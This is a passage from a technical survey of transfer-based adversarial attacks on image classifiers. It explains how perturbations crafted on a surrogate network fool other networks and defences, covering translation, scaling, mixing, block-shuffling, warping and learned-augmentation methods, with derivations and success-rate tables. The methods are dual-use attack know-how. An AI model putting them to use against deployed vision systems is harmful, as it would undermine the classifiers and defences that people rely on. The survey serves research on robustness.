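A single row of pixels is enough to show how it works. Suppose $T_s$ moves the image $s$ places to the right, so that pixel $a$ of the image becomes pixel $a+s$ of the copy. Write $g^{(s)}$ for the surrogate's gradient at the shifted copy and $g$ for its gradient at the unshifted image. Ignoring the edges, the chain rule gives

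$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_a}\sum_s w_s\, J(T_s(x),y) = \sum_s w_s\, g^{(s)}_{a+s}.$$

So far this is exact. Dong and colleagues then assume that small shifts barely change the gradient, $g^{(s)} \approx g$, which turns the right-hand side into

$$\sum_s w_s\, g_{a+s}.$$

Before step 3, the attacker calculates one gradient at the unshifted image and convolves it with a grid of weights called a kernel. The convolution replaces each gradient value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.

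For example, suppose the gradient for three neighbouring pixels is (4, −3, 4), and the kernel is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The middle value becomes

$$\tfrac14\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\cdot(-3) + \tfrac14\cdot 4 = 0.5,$$

so its sign flips, and the attack raises a pixel that it would otherwise have lowered. If the values beyond the edges are zero, the outer two become 1.25, and the attack raises all three pixels. To a first approximation, that increases the surrogate's loss by 4 − 3 + 4 = 5 for each unit of change. Following the original signs would have increased it by 11. The attacker gives up more than half of the gain on the surrogate to get a smooth perturbation instead of one that alternates from pixel to pixel.

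Dong and colleagues justify the assumption by translation invariance, the idea that a classifier should recognise an object wherever it is in the picture. To check this, they shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels in each direction and found that the average losses of four networks changed smoothly. This is weak support, because the derivation needs the gradients at the original and shifted images to be nearly equal, and even equal losses don't guarantee that.

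Perfect translation invariance would make the shortcut wrong. If shifting never changed the loss of any image, the gradient would move with the image. In the example, a copy shifted one place to the right would have the gradient (4, −3, 4) one place to the right, and moving it back would give (4, −3, 4) again. Every copy would give the same gradient, so the average in the middle would still be −3 and using shifted copies would make no difference to the attack, but the convolution would still flip the sign of the middle value.

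It therefore seems safer to think of TI as smoothing the gradient, regardless of what actually shifting the image would have done. Zou and colleagues describe it as a Gaussian blur. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) varies the kernel across the image according to the local texture. The paper keeps "translation-invariant" in the method's name but concedes in a footnote that the method technically isn't.

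Dong and colleagues tried three kernels: one that weights all shifts equally, one whose weights decrease linearly as the shift grows (the kernel in the example is its smallest version), and one whose weights follow a Gaussian bell curve. Equal weights did worst. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and DI added, the attack's success rate against one adversarially trained network was 32.6% with equal weights, 45.2% with the linear kernel and 46.9% with the Gaussian. Success also rose with the size of the kernel and levelled off at about 15 by 15.

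The main experiment used 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16 and eight defences. Three defences were adversarially trained networks, and the other five cleaned or altered the image before classifying it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, momentum alone had an average success rate of 14.5% against the eight defences, and adding TI raised it to 29.5%. When Dong and colleagues used momentum and DI to attack four ordinary networks at once, adding TI raised the average from 61.9% to 82.0%.

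TI improved transfer much less against undefended networks. Dong and colleagues used a smaller 7 by 7 kernel for these victims because ordinary networks rely on similar image regions. The success rate of attacks made on Inception-v3 rose only from 47.1% to 52.4% against Inception-v4, although it rose from 50.3% to 63.4% against VGG-16. Adding TI to DI sometimes reduced success. For attacks made on ResNet-v2-152 and tested on Inception-v4, the rate fell from 77.8% to 73.9%. Choosing a kernel size to suit the victim also assumes that the attacker knows whether the victim has a defence.

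Some of TI's benefit may depend on the sign step, which moves a pixel value with a tiny gradient as far as one with a huge gradient. Dong and colleagues repeated the ensemble attacks with a limit on the perturbation's overall (Euclidean) size instead of on the largest change to any pixel value. TI then added only about 1 point on average to one-step attacks, compared with 15 points under the usual limit. For momentum attacks it added 17 points instead of 27. However, the perturbations were also smaller overall in the Euclidean experiments, which could explain some of the difference.

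### Scale invariance: dimmed copies

By default, SI makes five copies of the image and divides their pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. Lin and colleagues chose this alteration because the loss stayed roughly the same when they dimmed clean photographs. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) describes the copies as points on a straight path from the image to a plain-coloured one, which is black for SI.

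Lin and colleagues tentatively attribute the level loss to batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each signal inside the network and divides the result by its typical spread. The division would cancel the dimming if the network measured the average and the spread on the dimmed image itself. But a trained network normally uses fixed values stored during training, which don't change when the image gets darker, so batch normalisation is at best part of the answer. Networks may tolerate dimming because they learned from photographs taken in all kinds of light.

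Dimming a copy also shrinks the perturbation in it. A pixel change of 16 in the image is a change of only 1 in the darkest copy, so the chain rule divides that copy's gradient by 16. If the surrogate were equally sensitive to every copy, the undimmed image would supply about 52% of the total gradient and the darkest copy about 3%. For all five to count equally, the surrogate would have to be 16 times as sensitive to the darkest copy as to the original. This would happen if the loss were exactly the same at every brightness, but then SI would add nothing, for the reason given in the previous section.

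Lin and colleagues tested SI on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. When they added SI to the Nesterov version of momentum, the attack still fooled the surrogate every time.

| Victim | Without SI | With SI |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 51.4% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 6.4% to 12.9% | 17.4% to 31.6% |

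These gains are large for such a simple change, but the attack calculated five gradients per step with SI and one without it.

### The three side by side

The original papers used different budgets, images and baselines, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Wang, He and colleagues (2021) ran all three attacks under the same conditions in *Admix*, as baselines for their own new attack. They added each one to MI-FGSM, with a budget of 16, ten steps and Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The last two columns show averages over three victim models each.

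| Attack | Gradients per step | Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 100.0% | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| with DI | 1 | 99.0% | 59.5% | 15.8% |
| with TI (7 by 7 kernel) | 1 | 100.0% | 44.0% | 19.8% |
| with SI | 5 | 100.0% | 66.5% | 26.8% |

SI leads in both victim columns, but it computes five times as many gradients as DI. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, its lead over DI on ordinary victims disappears. SI fooled the three Inception networks 75.2%, 68.9% and 69.0% of the time, and DI fooled them 75.8%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time.

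DI adds 18.9 points on ordinary victims and TI adds only 3.4, but on adversarially trained victims TI adds more, 9.1 points compared with 5.1 for DI. This is a little surprising, because DI's random padding also shifts the image, by up to 31 pixels. If TI's convolution were a good substitute for real shifts, the two attacks should help against roughly the same victims. DI also resizes the image and uses larger shifts than TI, so the difference doesn't prove that TI works by smoothing, but it is consistent with that suspicion.

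Smooth perturbations may work particularly well against adversarially trained networks. Gu and colleagues describe work that found neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, especially in robust networks, so the effects of a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel would mostly cancel out.

### Combining them

The three attacks alter different parts of the procedure, so an attacker can combine them. In each step of Lin and colleagues' version, the attacker makes the five dimmed copies, then gives each one its own random resize and padding with probability $p$. They calculate the five gradients, average them, convolve the average with the TI kernel, and add the result to the momentum total as usual. The whole attack takes about as much computation as SI alone, because DI and TI require no extra gradients.

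In Lin and colleagues' tests, examples crafted on Inception-v3 with this combination and Nesterov momentum fooled ordinary victims 75.7% to 85.5% of the time and adversarially trained ones 40.7% to 61.5%. Adding TI raised the average success rate on the three adversarially trained victims from 30.6% to 53.0%, but barely changed it on the three ordinary victims (80.6% without TI and 80.7% with it). An attacker who knows that the victim has no defence could therefore leave TI out.

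DI and TI also work better together against defences. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with attacks crafted on Inception-v3, adding DI to momentum gained about 5 points on average over the eight defences, adding TI gained 15, and adding both gained 27. Zou and colleagues suggest that DI may put the gradient into a form that survives TI's blur. Blurring a gradient destroys detail, but they observed that TI's blur leaves an image made of horizontal and vertical stripes almost intact. They also found such stripes, where the gradient is zero, in the gradients from resized and padded copies. Their evidence is mostly pictures, and they call the explanation an intuition.

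With four ordinary networks as surrogates, the full combination averaged a 93.5% success rate against the three adversarially trained victims. Against six other defences, Lin and colleagues found that it averaged 90.3%, compared with 75.6% for DI and TI without SI or Nesterov momentum, and 38.9% for MI-FGSM. The most resistant defence was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote, but the attack still succeeded 71.4% of the time. The combination has since become a standard baseline for new attacks, including those of Yun and colleagues.

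## How do later attacks mix, cut, warp and learn their transformations?

DI, TI and SI each apply one kind of transformation to the whole image. Later attacks still average gradients over altered copies, apply momentum and take a small step, but they make the copies differently. Some mix in other images or rescale the image's frequencies. Others transform parts of the image separately, or search for good alterations while the attack runs. Most of these attacks calculate 15 to 20 gradients per step, compared with one for DI and five for SI.

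### Mixing in a second image

Admix, which Wang, He and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a faint second picture to the first. The attacker picks three images from other classes, adds a fifth of each one to its own copy of the current image, and then makes five scaled versions of each mixture, as SI does. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, give these as the settings for Admix. They produce 15 copies of the form

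$$\gamma\,(x_t + 0.2\,x'),$$

where $x'$ is the other image and γ is the scale factor. With the share set to zero instead of 0.2, Admix reduces to SI.

Admix was inspired by Mixup, a training method that blends two images and their labels. Suppose a pixel value is 120 in a photograph of a cat and 80 in one of a car. Mixup with shares of 80% and 20% gives 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112, and the network learns to answer 80% cat and 20% car. Admix gives 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 136 before scaling, and the label is still "cat". Keeping the label makes sense in an attack because an untargeted attacker wants the network to stop answering "cat". A blended label would use up part of the perturbation on suppressing "car", which is not in the clean image.

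Comparing Admix with SI gives a rough test of how much mixing helps. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, perturbations made on ResNet-18 fooled Inception-v3 79.3% of the time with SI and 83.6% with Admix. But Admix used three times as many gradients, so mixing may account for less than the full 4.3-point difference.

### Rescaling frequencies

The spectrum simulation attack (SSA) alters the image after a cosine transform, which expresses it as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves form the broad shapes and high-frequency waves form the fine texture. Each wave has a coefficient that sets its strength. At each step, the attacker adds random noise to the image, transforms it, multiplies each coefficient by its own random factor, and converts the result back into an image. With the usual setting of 0.5, the factors lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

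For example, two pixels with values (120, 80) have an average of 100, and each differs from it by 20. The average represents the slow wave and the difference represents the fast wave. Multiplying the average by 0.9 and the difference by 1.5 gives 90 and 30, so the new pixels are (120, 60). The pair is slightly darker and has much more contrast. If all the factors were equal, the whole image would just get brighter or dimmer, as in SI.

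There is little evidence that altering frequencies works especially well. Wang and colleagues tried ten alterations one at a time in their own attack, and one based on the cosine transform helped least, though it still beat plain MI-FGSM by 7.6 points. In *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, Zhou, Li and colleagues found that perturbations made by blending images in the ordinary way transferred much better than those made with a method that blends them by frequency. Neither test used SSA itself.

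The published settings for SSA also differ. Wang and colleagues give the noise a standard deviation equal to the full budget of 16, while Zhou and colleagues list 1.6 as the default. One of these may be a misprint, but the tenfold difference matters because SSA is a baseline that new attacks have to beat.

### Treating each block separately

Wang and colleagues argue that all these attacks have the same weakness, which is that they alter the image globally. Their *structure-invariant attack* (SIA) cuts the image at random positions into three rows and three columns of blocks. It then applies a randomly chosen alteration to each block:

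- a vertical or horizontal shift,
- a vertical or horizontal flip,
- a rotation by 180 degrees,
- a change of brightness,
- added noise,
- resizing,
- a change to the cosine transform,
- dropout, which blanks out random parts.

The attacker makes 20 such copies per step and averages their gradients. Wang and colleagues call the position of the blocks relative to each other the structure of the image. A dog's head may be upside down in a copy, but it's still at the correct end of the body.

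They arrived at this design by comparing how much existing attacks change an image with how well those attacks transfer. They measured the change with LPIPS, which compares a separate network's internal signals on the original and changed images. Higher scores mean the images look less alike. The surrogate was ResNet-18 and the victim was Inception-v3.

| Attack | Gradients per step | LPIPS distance from original | Success on victim |
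|---|---|---|---|
| TI | 1 | 0.25 | 57.4% |
| DI | 1 | 0.43 | 77.6% |
| SI | 5 | 0.48 | 79.3% |
| SSA | 20 | 0.54 | 80.6% |
| Admix | 15 | 0.73 | 83.6% |

The ordering is perfect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that more diverse copies transfer better as long as the meaning of the image survives. The table is weak evidence for this, however, because it has only five rows and the attacks that change the image most also tend to use more gradients. LPIPS here also measures how far the copies are from the original, not how much they differ from each other. An attack that always inverted the colours would score high even though every copy would be identical.

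The pattern also depends on the surrogate. The five attacks in the table used ResNet-18 as the surrogate, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Wang and colleagues also attacked two *vision transformers*, which cut the image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. To their surprise, DI transferred better than Admix when a transformer was the surrogate.

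Their ablations, which remove or change one part of the attack at a time, are better evidence. The ablations used perturbations made on ResNet-18 and averaged the success rate over seven victims. Plain MI-FGSM reached 59.7%, SIA with only its weakest alteration reached 67.3%, and the full attack reached 92.1%. Any two alterations together did better than one. Removing any one of the ten from the full attack lowered the success rate by between 1.4 points and 3.8 points (for the 180-degree rotation), so no single alteration is essential.

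To test whether dividing the image into blocks helps, a control experiment applied the same alterations to the whole image nine times, matching SIA's nine blocks. The control beat MI-FGSM but always did worse than SIA. If the nine alterations were applied one after another, though, the control images were probably distorted much more than the SIA copies, in which each part of the picture is altered only once. The test therefore doesn't clearly separate the benefit of altering blocks individually from the benefit of distorting the image less.

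### Moving and bending the image to change what networks look at

*Block shuffle and rotation* (BSR) allows blocks to change position. The attacker cuts the image into two rows and two columns, shuffles the four blocks, and rotates each by a random angle of up to 24 degrees. As with SIA, the attacker usually makes 20 copies.

The argument for BSR involves *attention heatmaps*, which mark the parts of an image that counted most in a network's decision. They can be drawn for any image classifier and have no special connection to the attention mechanism inside transformers. If the surrogate recognises a dog by its ears and the victim recognises it by its legs, a perturbation concentrated on the ears may not transfer. Shuffling disrupts the surrogate's heatmap, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, reduces the differences in attention between models. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) say in *Enhancing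 Adversarial Transferability Through Block Stretch and Shrink* that varied heatmaps make the attack work on broader regions of the image.

This is close to the reasoning behind TI. Dong and colleagues found that ordinary networks rely on similar regions, so by this argument there is much less reason to spread the perturbation when attacking them than when attacking defended networks. Yet BSR also helps a great deal against ordinary networks.

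DeCoWA (deformation-constrained warping attack) bends the image instead of cutting it. Each copy looks like a picture printed on a rubber sheet and pulled unevenly, so neighbouring parts stay connected. The constraint keeps the deformation from ruining the overall content.

Liu and colleagues think that BSR and SIA produce varied heatmaps but do too little to protect the content of the image, while DeCoWA protects the content but its heatmaps vary too little. They support this with example images and heatmaps from ResNet-18, which illustrate the claim but don't measure it.

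### Learning which alterations to use

All the attacks so far draw their alterations from a fixed menu, whether or not a particular alteration does any good. The adversarial transformation-enhanced transfer attack (ATTA) instead trains a second network to alter the image. This network learns to destroy the perturbation, so that the surrogate classifies the altered image correctly again, and the attacker looks for a perturbation that survives. In outline, the two sides are solving

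$$\max_{\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \min_{T}\ J_f(T(x^{adv}),y),$$

where $T$ ranges over the alterations that the second network can learn. Xie and colleagues had called images that stop working after resizing "hard examples" for the attacker. ATTA goes looking for the hardest ones, where DI waits for them to turn up at random.

In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present L2T, an attack that adjusts the odds of choosing each alteration while it runs, without training a second network. Small experiments motivated this approach. They tested five alterations (crop, rotation, shuffle, scaling and mixing), with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and nine other models as victims. With a single step, shuffling worked best on a picture of a dog. With two steps, a crop followed by scaling fooled six of the nine victims, and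 crops did slightly better than shuffles on average. With three steps, the best sequence was shuffle, rotate, shuffle, and the worst of those shown combined three different alterations (scaling, shuffle, rotation).

They conclude that the best alteration changes from step to step and that more variety doesn't always help. The first conclusion needs more data, because three steps with five choices allow 125 sequences, and the best of 125 on a handful of images will look good even if the order makes no difference. An attacker also can't find the best sequence in a normal attack by trying them all, because ten steps allow 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sequences and the attacker can't see how the victim models respond.

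So L2T uses the surrogate's loss as a guide. Each alteration $o$ has a probability $p_o$. At every step, the attacker draws $L$ chains of $K$ alterations, calculates the average gradient over the $L$ altered copies, and updates the image with momentum as usual. The attacker then updates the probabilities by

$$p_o \leftarrow p_o + \rho \sum_{l=1}^{L} J_f(\varphi_l(x_t),y)\,\frac{\partial P(\varphi_l)}{\partial p_o},$$

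where $\varphi_l$ is the $l$-th chain, $P(\varphi_l)$ is the product of the probabilities of its members, and ρ is a learning rate. For chains of length one, the derivative is 1. If two alterations each have a probability of 0.2, their copies have losses of 2 and 5, and ρ is 0.01, the new values are 0.22 and 0.25. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so alterations that weren't drawn become less likely.

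ATTA and L2T therefore search in opposite directions. ATTA looks for alterations that lower the surrogate's loss, because those break the attack, while L2T favours alterations under which the loss is already high. The loss could be high because the perturbation works especially well on those copies, or because the alteration has badly damaged the picture, as in the earlier example where dimming alone changed the predicted label from cat to dog. Zhu and colleagues warn that some combinations damage the image and lose information the attack needs, but their update rule cannot distinguish a damaged copy from a useful one.

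### Sampling networks near the surrogate

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, CVPR 2025) returns to the idea that altering the image gives the attacker another network. The hypothesis space is the set of all functions that turn an image into class scores, so every classifier is a point in it. The attacker has one point, the surrogate, and wants to sample others nearby.

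"Nearby" needs a definition of distance. Guo and colleagues let $F(h)$ be the average loss of classifier $h$ over natural images and define

$$d(h_1,h_2) = |F(h_1)-F(h_2)|.$$

The surrogate and the victims are all good classifiers, so their average losses all lie between zero and some small number $a$. Any two of these losses therefore differ by less than $a$, so every victim is in the surrogate's neighbourhood.

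This is correct, but it shows only that the surrogate and the victims perform about equally well, which was already known, and it explains very little about transfer. Two networks can have the same average loss, and therefore a distance of zero, when one misclassifies cats and the other misclassifies trucks. The average also covers only natural images, and networks that agree on those may respond quite differently to a perturbation.

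The attack doesn't depend on this argument, though. Guo and colleagues call it OPS, for operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation. An operator is an alteration such as DI's resizing, SI's scaling or one of the common training augmentations. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient at the current, unaltered image.
2. Draw $N_e$ patterns of random noise. Their maximum size ranges from half the budget to three times the budget, or from 8 to 48 when ε = 16.
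3. For each noise pattern, build a new pool of operators with equal numbers of single operators and chains of two, three and four. Draw $N_p$ from the pool.
4. For each draw, add the noise to the image, apply the operator, and calculate the gradient.
5. Average all the gradients, add the result to the momentum total, and take the usual small step.

The noise can exceed the budget because it exists only in the copies. Over $T$ steps, the attack computes $T(N_pN_e+1)$ gradients. With the default ten steps and $N_p = N_e = 5$, that is 10 × 26 = 260 gradients, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM and 200 for SIA.

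Larger settings require far more computation. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a vision transformer as the victim, 260 gradients gave a success rate of 58.7%. Raising both numbers to 10 took 1,010 gradients and gave 71.2%. Raising them to 30 took 9,010 gradients, about nine times as many, and added only 5.1 points, for a rate of 76.3%. At the smallest settings, DI and a close relative of it did better than OPS for the computation they used. Guo and colleagues explain that most operators are less effective than DI's, and a small sample may contain none that are as effective.

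They also report that it makes little difference whether the attacker first increases the number of noise patterns or the number of operators. The attacker draws 25 operators whether they use 25 noise patterns with one operator each or one pattern with 25 operators. If both settings transfer about equally well, the 24 extra noise patterns contributed almost nothing, and the useful variety came from the operators.

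The result was different for 3D point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Guo and colleagues used mostly rigid movements as operators for these, and adding noise patterns helped more than adding operators. They suggest that the operators were too similar. Against one victim network, Point-PN, which has an unusual design, the attack succeeded less often as it used more computation.

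### Shrinking, repeating and stretching

Two other attacks from 2025 return to simple geometry. Zhou and colleagues presented one of them, *spatial invariance diversity* (SID), at the ICCV conference. Because a classifier usually recognises an object wherever it appears in an image, they conclude that the network must have useful responses to the object at many positions, and that attacks which leave the object in place reach only one set of those responses.

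The attacker cuts the image into two rows and two columns. Each block has a 50% chance of receiving a miniature of the whole picture, so a photograph of one dog may end up containing several. The attacker merges the miniature with the block in one of two ways. *Linear fusion* averages the two pixel by pixel, while *frequency fusion* combines the low frequencies of the block with the high frequencies of the miniature. The attacker also flips the image and its blocks at random, then shrinks the result and pads it back to the original size at a random position. Over the 20 copies, the scale falls from 99.5% to 90%. For an image 299 pixels wide, the smallest copy is about 269 pixels wide and can shift by about 30 pixels.

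This is closely related to DI, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether the gain came only from making 20 copies. They gave DI the same number of copies and removed the miniatures from SID. SID still transferred better to several victims, which suggests that its graded sizes help. Of the attack's two halves, the miniatures contributed more against ordinary networks, while shrinking and moving contributed more against adversarially trained ones.

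Linear fusion resembles Admix, but it mixes the image with a miniature of itself instead of an image from another class. It worked clearly better than the other fusion method, though using both worked better still. So the second image doesn't have to come from another class to improve transfer. Changing the miniature's weight made little difference.

Liu and colleagues posted *block stretch and shrink* (BSS) in November 2025 to address the faults they found in BSR, SIA and DeCoWA. The attacker divides the width of the image into three strips by cutting at two random points. Each cut must be at least 35 pixels from the edge and 40 pixels from the other cut, so that no strip is too thin to show anything. The attacker then stretches some strips and shrinks others by random amounts, keeping the total width the same, and repeats the process along the height. The parts of the image stay in order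 and connected, as in DeCoWA, but their proportions change abruptly from one block to the next.

In a later version of the method, Liu and colleagues added a *projection operator*, which tilts the image as if a camera were viewing it at an angle. Used alone, the operator did well with tilts of up to 30 degrees. They reduced the maximum to 15 degrees when they combined the operator with stretching, because the two together might distort the image too much.

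### Variety against recognisable content

In almost all these papers, the copies should vary as much as possible while still showing the same thing. The second requirement is a looser form of Lin and colleagues' condition that an alteration should preserve the loss, and at some point it has to conflict with the first.

The ablation of BSS shows the conflict most directly. Liu and colleagues made perturbations on ResNet-18 with 30 copies per step, varying whether the stretching ran in one direction or two and whether the cuts had to be spaced apart. The table gives success rates against a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

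| Version | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No stretching | 41.3% | 19.2% |
| One direction, cuts anywhere | 87.5% | 57.8% |
| One direction, spaced cuts | 88.6% | 55.2% |
| Two directions, cuts anywhere | 86.9% | 63.8% |
| Two directions, spaced cuts | 94.5% | 71.0% |

Spacing the cuts reduces variety because it rules out some possible copies. When the stretching runs in one direction, spacing makes little difference and even lowers success by 2.6 points on the transformer. When it runs in two directions and the distortion is stronger, spacing raises success by 7.6 points on ResNet-101 and 7.2 on the transformer. Without spacing, adding the second direction slightly reduces success on ResNet-101. Protecting the content seems to matter mainly when the alterations are strong enough to damage it.

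Cutting the image into more blocks also helps only up to a point. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SIA improved up to three rows and columns, then declined slightly up to five. SID peaked at two rows and columns. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to miniatures that are too small for the network to recognise, while Wang and colleagues say that very varied copies make the average gradient noisier. SIA did worst with a single copy per step and improved until about 20 copies, which fits the noise explanation.

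The difference matters to an attacker because averaging over more copies reduces noise but doesn't restore lost content. If noise is the problem, more variety would keep helping, given enough computation. Running SIA with five rows and columns and several hundred copies would help to tell the two apart.

It's also unclear what a transformation must preserve in the image. SIA keeps every block in its place because Wang and colleagues consider the arrangement important for recognition, while BSR scrambles the blocks. Yet when Guo and colleagues ran both attacks from ResNet-18, the attacks' success rates were within 1.5 points of each other on all seven ordinary victims. DeCoWA, which keeps the image in one piece, did slightly worse than both on ResNet-101 but fooled the vision transformer 56.1% of the time, compared with 42.5% for SIA and 41.1% for BSR. Keeping the image intact may therefore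 matter more when the victim's design is very different from the surrogate's, but these attacks differ in too many other ways for this comparison alone to show that.

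## Which augmentations help, and does adding more keep helping?

Most of the attacks so far use a few hand-picked alterations. Many more are used in ordinary training, so Yun and colleagues collected 46 augmentations from a survey and two software libraries to try inside an attack. These include colour changes, blurs, deletions, rotations, style transfer and artificial fog.

The tests used twelve networks that classify ImageNet photographs, four of them adversarially trained, and six that classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures. The attack was MI-FGSM with ten steps and, for most ImageNet tests, a budget of 16. Yun and colleagues first tested ten of the augmentations one at a time, then every combination of seven methods, and finally ran a search over all 46 plus the older attacks. Most of the 46 therefore have no published result of their own.

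### One augmentation at a time

None of the ten could compete with existing attacks alone, so Yun and colleagues added each one to the combination of DI, SI and TI. That combination by itself averaged an 81.8% success rate when its attacks were transferred from Inception-v3 to the other eleven ImageNet networks.

| Added to DI, SI and TI | What it does to the copy | Average success |
|---|---|---|
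| Greyscale | removes the colour | 87.0% |
| Colour jitter | randomly changes hue, contrast, saturation and brightness | 85.9% |
| Random erasing | fills a rectangle with random pixels | 84.9% |
| Channel swap | exchanges blue and green | 84.8% |
| Cutout | blacks out a rectangle | 84.1% |
| Fancy PCA | shifts the overall colour balance | 83.5% |
| AutoAugment | applies alterations picked by a trained controller | 82.9% |
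| Nothing | | 81.8% |
| Sharpening | exaggerates edges | 80.1% |
| Style transfer | repaints the image in the style of a Picasso self-portrait | 73.5% |
| CutMix | pastes in a rectangle from another image | 54.0% |

The attack with greyscale computes ten gradients per step and the combination without greyscale computes five, so some of the 5.2-point gain could come from the extra computation. But the other additions probably needed about as much computation, and three of them made the attack worse.

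Greyscale surprisingly came first, even though it isn't random. Its formula suggests a possible reason. Each pixel's grey value is 0.299 times its red value plus 0.587 times its green plus 0.114 times its blue, and the surrogate receives that grey value in all three channels. By the chain rule, the gradients for red, green and blue are the same number multiplied by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, so they always have the same sign. The gradients from a greyscale copy can therefore push a pixel lighter or darker but never redder or bluer. This could help if networks differ more in how they use colour than in how they use light and shade, but Yun and colleagues didn't test that. They did find that the three weights hardly mattered as long as each was above 0.1, which is what we'd expect if greyscale helps because the gradients share a sign.

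Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021), in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about colour. Their attack, AITL, trains a small network to predict how well a chain of alterations will work on an image, then adjusts the chain to raise the predicted success rate. They found that scaling the pixel values helped most, and geometric alterations such as resizing, rotation and shear helped more than changes to brightness, sharpness or saturation.

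The two results may be compatible. Yun and colleagues added colour changes to an attack that already scaled, resized and shifted the image, so another geometric change might have helped less. Neither ranking shows which augmentation is best in general, because how much each one helps depends on what the attack already does.

### Why does CutMix fail?

CutMix is one of the more successful augmentations in ordinary training. In a separate study, *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019), it reduced a ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet from 23.68% to 21.40%, while Cutout reduced it only to 22.93%. Inside the attack, however, CutMix lowers transfer by 27.8 points, while Cutout raises it by 2.3. In a milder case, AutoAugment's controller learned to choose alterations that stop networks from overfitting, but using AutoAugment in the attack adds only 1.1 points to transfer.

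One difference is that in training, CutMix blends the two images' labels in proportion to area, much as Mixup does, while the attack keeps only the original image's label. Yun, Han and colleagues tested CutMix training with only the label of the larger part. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the error rate was 16.45% without CutMix, 14.47% with mixed labels and 15.89% with a single label. Using a single label removed most of the benefit, but the error rate was still lower than without CutMix, so the labels alone probably don't explain such a large loss in the attack.

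Hiding too much of the image is also unlikely to be why CutMix fails. CutMix covers up to half of the image, but Cutout covers up to 40% and still helps.

The rectangle's contents seem to matter more. Given a picture of a cat with a large piece of a car pasted over it, a surrogate may confidently answer "car" even before the attack begins. As with the dimmed cat earlier, a few such copies could outweigh all the others in the average gradient. During training, a network would learn to handle these pictures by adjusting its weights, but the surrogate's weights are fixed during an attack, so it can't adapt to them.

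Gentler ways of mixing images do work. Admix adds a picture from another class at only a fifth of its strength. *Improving Adversarial Transferability by Stable Diffusion* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) blends 60% of the current image with 40% of a picture that an image generator makes from it, using the true label as the prompt. A version of the attack that needs less computation generates these pictures only once, at the start. Perturbations made with this version on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-101 86.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% for Admix, although it used 100 gradients per step and Admix used 15. So an attack can mix in a large share of a second picture without hurting transferability if that picture shows the same kind of object.

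Yun and colleagues don't report how often the surrogate recognised the CutMix copies, so this explanation remains a guess. A better test would be to repeat the attack on a surrogate trained with CutMix.

CutMix is a counterexample to the idea that whatever helps networks generalise also helps perturbations transfer. It fits better with Lin and colleagues' narrower condition that an alteration should leave the surrogate's loss on clean images roughly unchanged.

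### Adding more

Yun and colleagues tested all 128 possible subsets of seven augmentation methods: greyscale, Cutout, sharpening, style transfer, AutoAugment, Admix, and the combination of DI, SI and TI, which they counted as one method. Across all pairs of subsets that differed by a single method, adding that method usually raised the success rate or left it about the same, but style transfer and sharpening sometimes lowered it. The best subset contained everything except style transfer. It included sharpening even though sharpening made the attack worse when it was the only method added to DI, SI and TI, so an augmentation's result on its own doesn't reliably predict its effect in a mixture.

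Yun and colleagues call the relationship between the number of augmentations and transferability "mostly monotonic". But they chose the seven methods because each performed well within its category, which excluded CutMix. Their finding that adding more usually helps is therefore limited to good augmentations.

The 46 augmentations, Admix, and the combination of DI, SI and TI make 48 methods, which can form about 280 trillion subsets. Yun and colleagues used a genetic search to explore them. They started with 20 random subsets, favoured those that transferred best, combined them in pairs, and made a few random changes. After two generations, the best subset contained 33 methods. The table gives success rates averaged over surrogates and victims. VMI is an existing technique that also averages gradients from random points near the image.

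| Attack | Copies per step | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI, SI and TI | 5 | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| with greyscale | 10 | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| with VMI | 105 | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Best subset of the seven | 30 | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| Best subset of the 48 | 165 | 92.6% | 91.8% |

The last row has the highest success rates in the table, though these adversarially trained victims are fairly weak. The list of 33 methods is less informative than the success rates, because the search tried only a few dozen of 280 trillion subsets, too few to show which methods are useful. The list includes both CutMix and style transfer and leaves out greyscale, random erasing and sharpening, but CutMix may just do little damage when it supplies only a few of the 165 copies.

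The search also started with large subsets, averaging about 26 methods, because each method had a 55% chance of being included. The winner was still among the largest subsets the search was likely to try, which is mild evidence that using more methods helps.

Yun and colleagues chose both winning subsets by their success against the same ImageNet networks used for the final results, which probably inflates the numbers a little. But the advantage also held on CIFAR-10, which the search hadn't used. Against a group of networks trained to resist transfer, the 33-method attack succeeded 80.0% of the time at the larger of two budgets, compared with 59.4% for the smaller winning subset and 52.6% for the best existing attack.

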